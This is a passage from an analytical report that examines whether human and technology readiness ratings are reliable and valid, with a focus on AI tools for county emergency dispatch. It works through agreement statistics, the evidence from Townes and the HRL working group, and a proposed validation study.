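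The survey's limits affect these numbers. Language models find companies with a strong web presence more easily than small firms that sell by word of mouth, and some of the product descriptions are inferences that no company confirmed. The market changes quickly, so details of individual products may already be out of date. The broad finding about missing information is more reliable, because the researchers looked hard for prices and still did not find enough.

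#### A clearinghouse could do the rating once

One of Jensen and colleagues' proposals is a national clearinghouse modelled on *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests products for shoppers. It would publish product evaluations, buyers' guides, model contract language and templates for small offices. They think it could launch within a year.

A clearinghouse would be a sensible place to produce readiness ratings. A one-person emergency office can't hire a human systems specialist, but a clearinghouse could hire several, test a dispatch program once with dispatchers from a range of counties, and publish the TRL, the HRL and the version it tested. The model contract could require suppliers to hand over their user-test reports and announce model changes. Suppliers would find it harder to ignore a clause used by hundreds of counties than a request from one.

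At the six weeks per product assumed earlier, a single team would need about 136 years to take all 1,179 products through the tests from HRL 5 to HRL 8, so the clearinghouse would have to choose its products carefully. It could start with those whose errors can kill, such as products that rank calls or draft evacuation alerts, and test meeting summarisers later.

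## Whether the ratings are reliable and valid

A clearinghouse that published an HRL for every dispatch program would help counties only if they could trust the number. Suppose it rated the call-ranking program at HRL 7. A careful buyer could ask four separate questions, and a good answer to one of them would not settle the others:

- Would a second team of assessors, working separately, also arrive at 7? This is inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different assessors give the same case the same rating.
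- Do the questions behind the rating cover what matters when dispatchers use such a program?
- Would the same questions have exposed the problems in earlier tools that failed?
- Do dispatchers make fewer dangerous mistakes with programs rated 7 than with programs rated 4?

The last three questions are about validity, which is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, including whether it predicts performance in use.

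### The developers' own agreement test

The working group that finished the scale in 2019 and 2020 ran a usability trial and an agreement test, which Salazar and colleagues describe. About 15 members joined the usability trial in online workshops. The leaders first used a past case to show them how to work through the yes/no questions and find the first one that would have revealed the problem. An expert on the case had placed that question at HRL 1. The members then did the same for ergonomic problems in a Coast Guard craft, first alone and then in small groups that had to agree on an answer. Afterwards each member filled in an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with ten statements such as "I thought the HRL scale was easy to use".

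To test agreement, each member read another past case alone and picked the first question that would have revealed the problem. The group then compared the picks with an expert's answer.

Neither result appears in the group's published accounts. Salazar and colleagues explain the methods but give no scores. The slides that See presented in November 2020, after work on the standard had begun, give no scores either.

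Good scores would still have left doubts, because the members' task differed from an assessor's. An assessor has to weigh test evidence and decide on a level, whereas the members knew that the case contained a problem and only had to find the question that matched it.

They were also specialists in human systems who were helping to develop the scale. Salazar and colleagues point out that people agree more when they have had training, and less when a tool or its subject is new to them. A county emergency manager would be new to both. One questionnaire statement was about needing a technical person's support to use the scale, but the specialists' answers would reveal little about whether the manager would need that support.

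The group also tested a shorter scale than the one assessors use now, with 74 questions instead of 100.

### How a score of 0.85 can hide a disagreement

The group measured agreement with an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of the assessors' ratings with the spread that random picks would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s² ÷ σ², where σ² = (A² − 1) ÷ 12

s² is the variance of the ratings, A is the number of options, and σ² is the variance expected if every option were equally likely. The index is 1 if everyone gives the same rating and 0 if the ratings vary as much as random picks would.

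If five assessors rate the human readiness of a system at 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, the mean is 6 and the sample variance, s², is 1. With nine levels, the variance expected if assessors chose levels at random, σ², is 80 ÷ 12, or about 6.67. The index of agreement, r_wg, is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ 6.67 = 0.85.

The five ratings range from simulations of parts of the job to tests in an operational environment, although the agreement looks strong. For a technology at TRL 7, the draft standard's written rules assign very high risk at HRL 5, high risk at HRL 6 and low risk at HRL 7. A manager who asked only one of the five assessors might be told that the risk is very high or that it is low, depending on the assessor.

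The same could happen with CLARKE. An assessor could argue that its building part is at TRL 5, 6 or 7, and if three assessors gave it 5, 6 and 7, they would also score 0.85.

The index doesn't fit the group's purpose well either. The group wanted to know how often members matched the expert's answer, but r_wg measures only how closely the members agree with one another. If the expert's answer was level 1 and every member picked level 5, the index would still be a perfect 1. Counting the members who matched the expert would have been more informative.

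The score also depends on the number of options, and Salazar and colleagues don't say whether they used the nine levels or the 74 questions. With 74 options, σ² is about 456, so picks with a standard deviation of five questions would score about 0.95, even though a difference of five questions can change the level.

### The same two pages, rated 1, 3, 5 and 8

Researchers have also done little to test whether raters agree on TRLs, although the scale is much older. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes reports no sign that anyone has established the reliability and validity of NASA's scale. Townes also lists 60 kinds of readiness level and doubts that researchers have properly validated more than a few, if any.

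Townes wanted a version for university offices that license inventions to companies. It has more precise definitions, examples for drugs, medical devices and other products, and an extra level 0 for new ideas. To test it, Townes invited 22 people with experience of judging technologies to rate ten summaries, each one or two pages long. Five replied. Four of them rated all ten summaries and did so again at least two weeks later. Here are their ratings for four of the summaries, with the raters always in the same order:

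| Summary | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 3, 4, 9 | 4, 4, 1, 6 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 8, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 7 | 6, 3, 3, 5 | 5, 6, 6, 5 |
| 9 | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 3, 5, 5, 9 |

Townes measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the technologies. The correlation was about zero in the first round and 0.21 in the second. With so few raters, the true second-round value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6. Raters agreed better with their own earlier ratings, at about 0.56. For example, the fourth rater gave summary 9 the top rating both times, while the other three never went above 6.

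For the same second-round ratings, r_wg averages about 0.6 across the ten summaries, nearly three times the intraclass correlation. The two measures differ because r_wg is calculated for one technology at a time, so it doesn't measure whether raters can tell a mature technology from an immature one. If every rater gave every technology a 5, r_wg would be perfect even though the ratings would be useless. The HRL working group tested agreement on a single case, so its test could not have detected this problem.

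Townes's pilot had four people rate short summaries, so it can't show how well a trained team with a full file of test results would agree. Such a team would probably agree better, since its members can discuss the evidence and ask for more. But a buyer who guesses a product's TRL from a brochure is in much the same position as Townes's raters. Townes concludes that rewording the scale can reduce differences between raters, but the pilot can't show this because nobody rated the summaries with NASA's original wording for comparison.

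Townes also suggests merging the ten levels into five. This would remove some small disagreements, but the first-round raters of summary 6 would still have chosen four of the five levels.

Agreement on HRLs could be harder. The standard sets no process for producing the data, as Handley notes, so two teams may collect different evidence about the same program and may answer different questions. Slides from NDIA (2015), the American defence industry's association, listed thresholds for reaching a level as an unsolved problem. They add that the outcome of a process has to count, not just its completion. The later scale requires specialists to be satisfied with people's performance but leaves them to decide how good that performance must be.

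### Checking the questions against other lists

The working group compared the human readiness level (HRL) scale with four existing standards to test whether it covers the right things: the US nuclear regulator's model for reviewing human factors work, the British defence ministry's guide JSP 912, a practice standard for human systems integration from the engineering body SAE, and an international standard on human-centred design. JSP 912 requires a project to name a human factors lead, and the HRL scale likewise requires projects to engage and fund human systems professionals. JSP 912 also calls for identifying user roles, and the HRL scale calls for describing the basic tasks of each role.

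Salazar and colleagues conclude that these comparisons show a sound technical basis. The comparisons make it less likely that the scale omits something the profession regards as basic. But specialists from the same profession wrote all of these documents, so the documents could all omit the same things. When Yalim and Handley adapted the scale to AI, for example, they had to add checks on training data and on retraining. Townes raises the same problem about asking experts whether a scale's content is right, because their answers reflect what they currently believe. In the TRL pilot, the content score was 0.8 out of 1, based on the answers of two people. Both called eight of the ten level definitions useful, and one had reservations about the other two definitions.

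In *Ready for Takeoff?*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Moens (2021) ran a similar comparison from outside the working group. Moens compared the HRL scale with five development projects, four established validation frameworks, one project manager's experience and an approach called cognitive systems engineering, and identified 23 improvements. Moens redesigned the scale and had five human factors specialists from different industries think aloud while using it. The sample is small, but an outsider was freer to look for gaps, and 23 improvements is a lot for a scale that its developers had just compared with four standards.

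Two other studies compare the scale with the records of real defence programmes. *Exploring the Synergy Between Human Systems Integration and Human Readiness Levels* analyses how far the human systems work in an Army software modernisation programme had addressed each question on the scale. This can show whether the questions suit a real programme's work, but not whether software that gets a "yes" is easier to use.

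*Evaluating the Utility of Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* describes a trial on an existing defence programme. The researchers worked out the programme's HRL from the findings of three official assessments of its human systems issues, written at different stages of the purchase, to see whether the HRL accurately captured those issues. The study's summary gives no ratings or result.

Even a close match would have been weak evidence that the HRL is right, because the HRL and the list of issues came from the same documents. It would show that the HRL summarises the assessments fairly, which would be useful to a busy manager. To test whether it is right, the researchers would need evidence independent of the assessments, such as records of soldiers' errors after release.

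### Searching past failures with the ending known

For each of several past cases, the working group also looked for the first question in the scale that would have revealed the problem. It then marked later questions that would also have revealed it, to count the chances to catch the problem. According to See's slides from November 2020, the group showed the scale's usefulness on three real-world cases.

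The members chose cases they knew firsthand, so they already knew which problem to look for. Some of the questions are also broad enough to fit almost any failure. One level 1 question that See lists is "Have potential key human system issues throughout the lifecycle been identified?" Someone who knows that a boat's seats injured its crew can say this question would have revealed the problem. But a team that had never seen the boat in use could have answered "yes" in good faith after listing ten other issues.

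The group would also have needed cases that turned out well. If assessors answer "no" as often for good designs as for bad ones, a manager cannot use a "no" to tell them apart. The published accounts cover only cases with a known problem, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

The Stinger missile shows how confident retrospective claims about readiness can become. *Incorporating Human Readiness Levels at Sandia National Laboratories* (See, Morris and colleagues, 2018) stated that the missile had "presumably" passed through all the required TRLs. The slides *History and Current Status of Human Readiness Levels* (See, 2019) stated that the Army fielded it at TRL 9. The Pentagon had not yet endorsed TRLs when the Army fielded the missile. The slides also state that with an HRL scale, developers would have recognised the gunners' difficulties earlier and reduced them before fielding.

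They may be right about the recognition. But it would have helped the gunners only if somebody asked the right question, an assessor honestly answered "no", that answer lowered the rating, and a manager spent money or time because of it. Searching old cases for a matching question tests only whether the question exists. Given the Army's focus on hardware at the time, a manager might have overruled a low rating.

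### What specialists and engineers thought of it

Several studies asked people whether they found the scale useful. In *The Development and Initial Evaluation of the Human Readiness Level Framework*, Phillips (2010) based the favourable verdict described earlier on replies from 15 of the 43 specialists who received a questionnaire. The 28 who didn't reply may have been less interested. The follow-up trial on an Air Force ground control station relied on a single expert, who thought the scale could help in writing the programme's human systems plan. Both evaluations used the first version of the scale, which later groups rewrote.

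Sandia's researchers held 24 interviews between 2015 and 2017 with 26 people, drawn from the engineers who would have to work with the ratings (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019). The staff preferred a TRL scale with human criteria built in, but they also saw some use in a separate HRL scale, an internal procedure for human factors work and a tool for estimating risks. In their early results, See and colleagues report that critics of a separate scale expected coworkers to resent another requirement, while critics of the combined scale pointed out that the technical and human sides of a product rarely advance at the same pace.

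The interviews also showed that design teams seldom consulted human factors specialists, and few of the people interviewed by early 2018 had taken any training in the subject. The interviewees' opinions are therefore good evidence of whether engineers would accept the scale, but not of whether it measures human readiness. The team planned to try its approach on up to three real development projects, and See's 2019 slides still listed a trial on current weapon programmes as a future step.

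Before the working group met in October 2019, four human systems specialists at Sandia reviewed the draft questions. They liked the question format because it gave assessors a standard process that was easy to follow. But they doubted that small programmes could pay for the full scale, and asked who would be responsible for the rating when several sites shared the work. One reviewer commented, "Products get built all the time without human factors input," and asked how to convince people that the scale was necessary. Evidence that higher ratings lead to fewer accidents would be most convincing.

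### Accidents, errors and cost

The safety argument for the scale rests on how often human error causes accidents. In slides from 2019, See attributes up to 45% of nuclear power plant accidents, 60% of aircraft accidents and 80% of NASA mishaps to human error. According to See, a person normally makes three to seven errors an hour and up to 15 in unusual conditions, while a toggle switch fails once in a million hours. See calls HRLs a leading indicator, which warns of trouble in advance, unlike errors in service, a lagging indicator that appears too late.

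The accident figures show that the problem is large, but not that HRLs reduce it. HRLs are a leading indicator only if tools with low ratings tend to have more trouble later than tools with high ratings. No published study appears to have compared HRLs with later accidents, errors or costs, and few programmes have HRLs to compare. The Pentagon cited no such comparison when it adopted the standard in 2025.

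The titles and summaries of some papers suggest that using the human readiness scale improves safety or performance. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, studied automation in the oil and gas industry and on self-steering ships, using literature reviews, case studies and interviews with industry experts. These methods can show why experts expect the scale to help, but can't measure whether it prevents accidents. Schwartz and Dodson (2021) acknowledge that the scale may have shortcomings, but write that using it results in better system performance. Testing this claim would require comparing similar programmes with and without the scale.

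The evidence on cost has the same gap. See and colleagues cite a NASA estimate that correcting an error after a system enters service can cost 30 to 1,500 times as much as correcting it early in development. The range is very wide, and the estimate supports early human factors work whether or not it includes a rating.

TRLs have somewhat better support here. In 1999, GAO linked immature technology to delays and cost overruns, and Phillips's thesis reprints a GAO chart of cost growth in 52 weapon programmes to show the effect. Good management may explain part of this link, since a careful manager is likely both to wait for mature technology and to control spending. In 2010, Phillips recommended linking HRLs to cost estimates, and a chart of cost growth by HRL would be the natural next step.

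#### Giving the levels an error rate

Boring proposes attaching testable numbers to the HRL scale. He divides the scale into three broad bands and gives each a range of human error rates from the nuclear industry, with lower rates in the higher bands. A team could then compare a system's predicted error rate with its error rate in use.

The SPAR-H method, which Boring used to calculate his worst case of one error in 4 attempts, also lowers its error estimate for good design. An obvious diagnosis divides the normal rate of one in 1,000 by ten, and a good interface halves the result, which gives one error in 20,000 attempts. The error rates for the best and worst designs in this illustration therefore differ by a factor of 5,000. If HRLs captured even part of that difference, it should show up clearly in operational data.

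The proposal is still preliminary. Boring assumes that errors fall as the HRL rises, provided the design process finds and removes them. He says other fields may need different error rates, and he leaves finer matching and worked examples to future work. An emergency service could not directly apply the rates from nuclear control rooms, where trained operators follow detailed procedures, to dispatchers with several callers waiting.

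### A test that could settle the matter

Such a test would need ratings from people who don't know how each system turned out. The cheapest version could use old files. Researchers would collect the pre-release design and test records of perhaps 40 systems, half of which later caused serious trouble for users. They would remove the names and any hint of the outcome, and ask several assessors to rate each system separately. If the troubled systems received clearly lower HRLs, the scale would have passed a test that the working group's search could not provide. Assessors might recognise a famous case such as the Stinger, so the researchers would choose obscure systems and leave out any that an assessor could identify. Old files may also lack the evidence that the questions require, so a low rating could simply mean poor record-keeping.

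A stronger version would track new tools as they go into service. Researchers could work with counties that have already decided to buy an AI tool, so that nobody releases a poor product for the sake of the experiment. Before each tool goes live, two teams of human systems specialists with no ties to the supplier would use the same evidence to rate it separately on both scales. They would give their sealed ratings to a third party.

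The ratings must be sealed because managers who see them may act on them and change the outcome. A county that learns its program is at HRL 4 might spend two months improving it. If the program then does well, the rating will look wrong even though it prompted the improvement. However, assessors who find a flaw that could kill a caller are ethically obliged to report it at once. The researchers would have to analyse those tools separately, and removing the worst tools from the main comparison would make a real link between ratings and errors harder to detect.

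During the first year, other researchers who don't know the ratings would record wrong decisions that staff made because of the tool, near misses, workarounds and the cost of changes. They would have to define each of these before anyone rated the tools. Staff may never notice some errors, so the researchers would also need to check a random sample of calls.

Real use can supply the large numbers of calls that staged tests lack. A centre that takes 200 calls a night handles 73,000 a year, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 calls would occur about 73 times a year.

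The number of tools is the harder limit. Suppose that the correlation between HRLs and error rates has a strength of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The researchers would need about 30 tools for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a strength of 0.3, they would need about 85. Disagreement between assessors makes the task harder still, because noise in the ratings hides part of the link:

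observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.45, and 37 tools would be enough to detect it. With a reliability of 0.21, as in Townes's second round, it would appear as 0.23, and the researchers would need about 150 tools. A sensible first step would therefore be to have five trained assessors rate the same ten systems from full files, and to repeat this with clearer instructions until they mostly agree.

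The HRL should also have to predict a tool's performance better than simpler measures do. The researchers could record the TRL, each assessor's overall guess about how the tool will do, and the errors that five dispatchers make with it in one afternoon. If those errors predicted performance in the first year as well as the HRL did, a small county could run the afternoon trial instead of answering the 100 questions. If the HRL predicted trouble that the trial missed, such as mistakes on rare calls or at the end of a long shift, paying specialists for the full assessment would be easier to justify.
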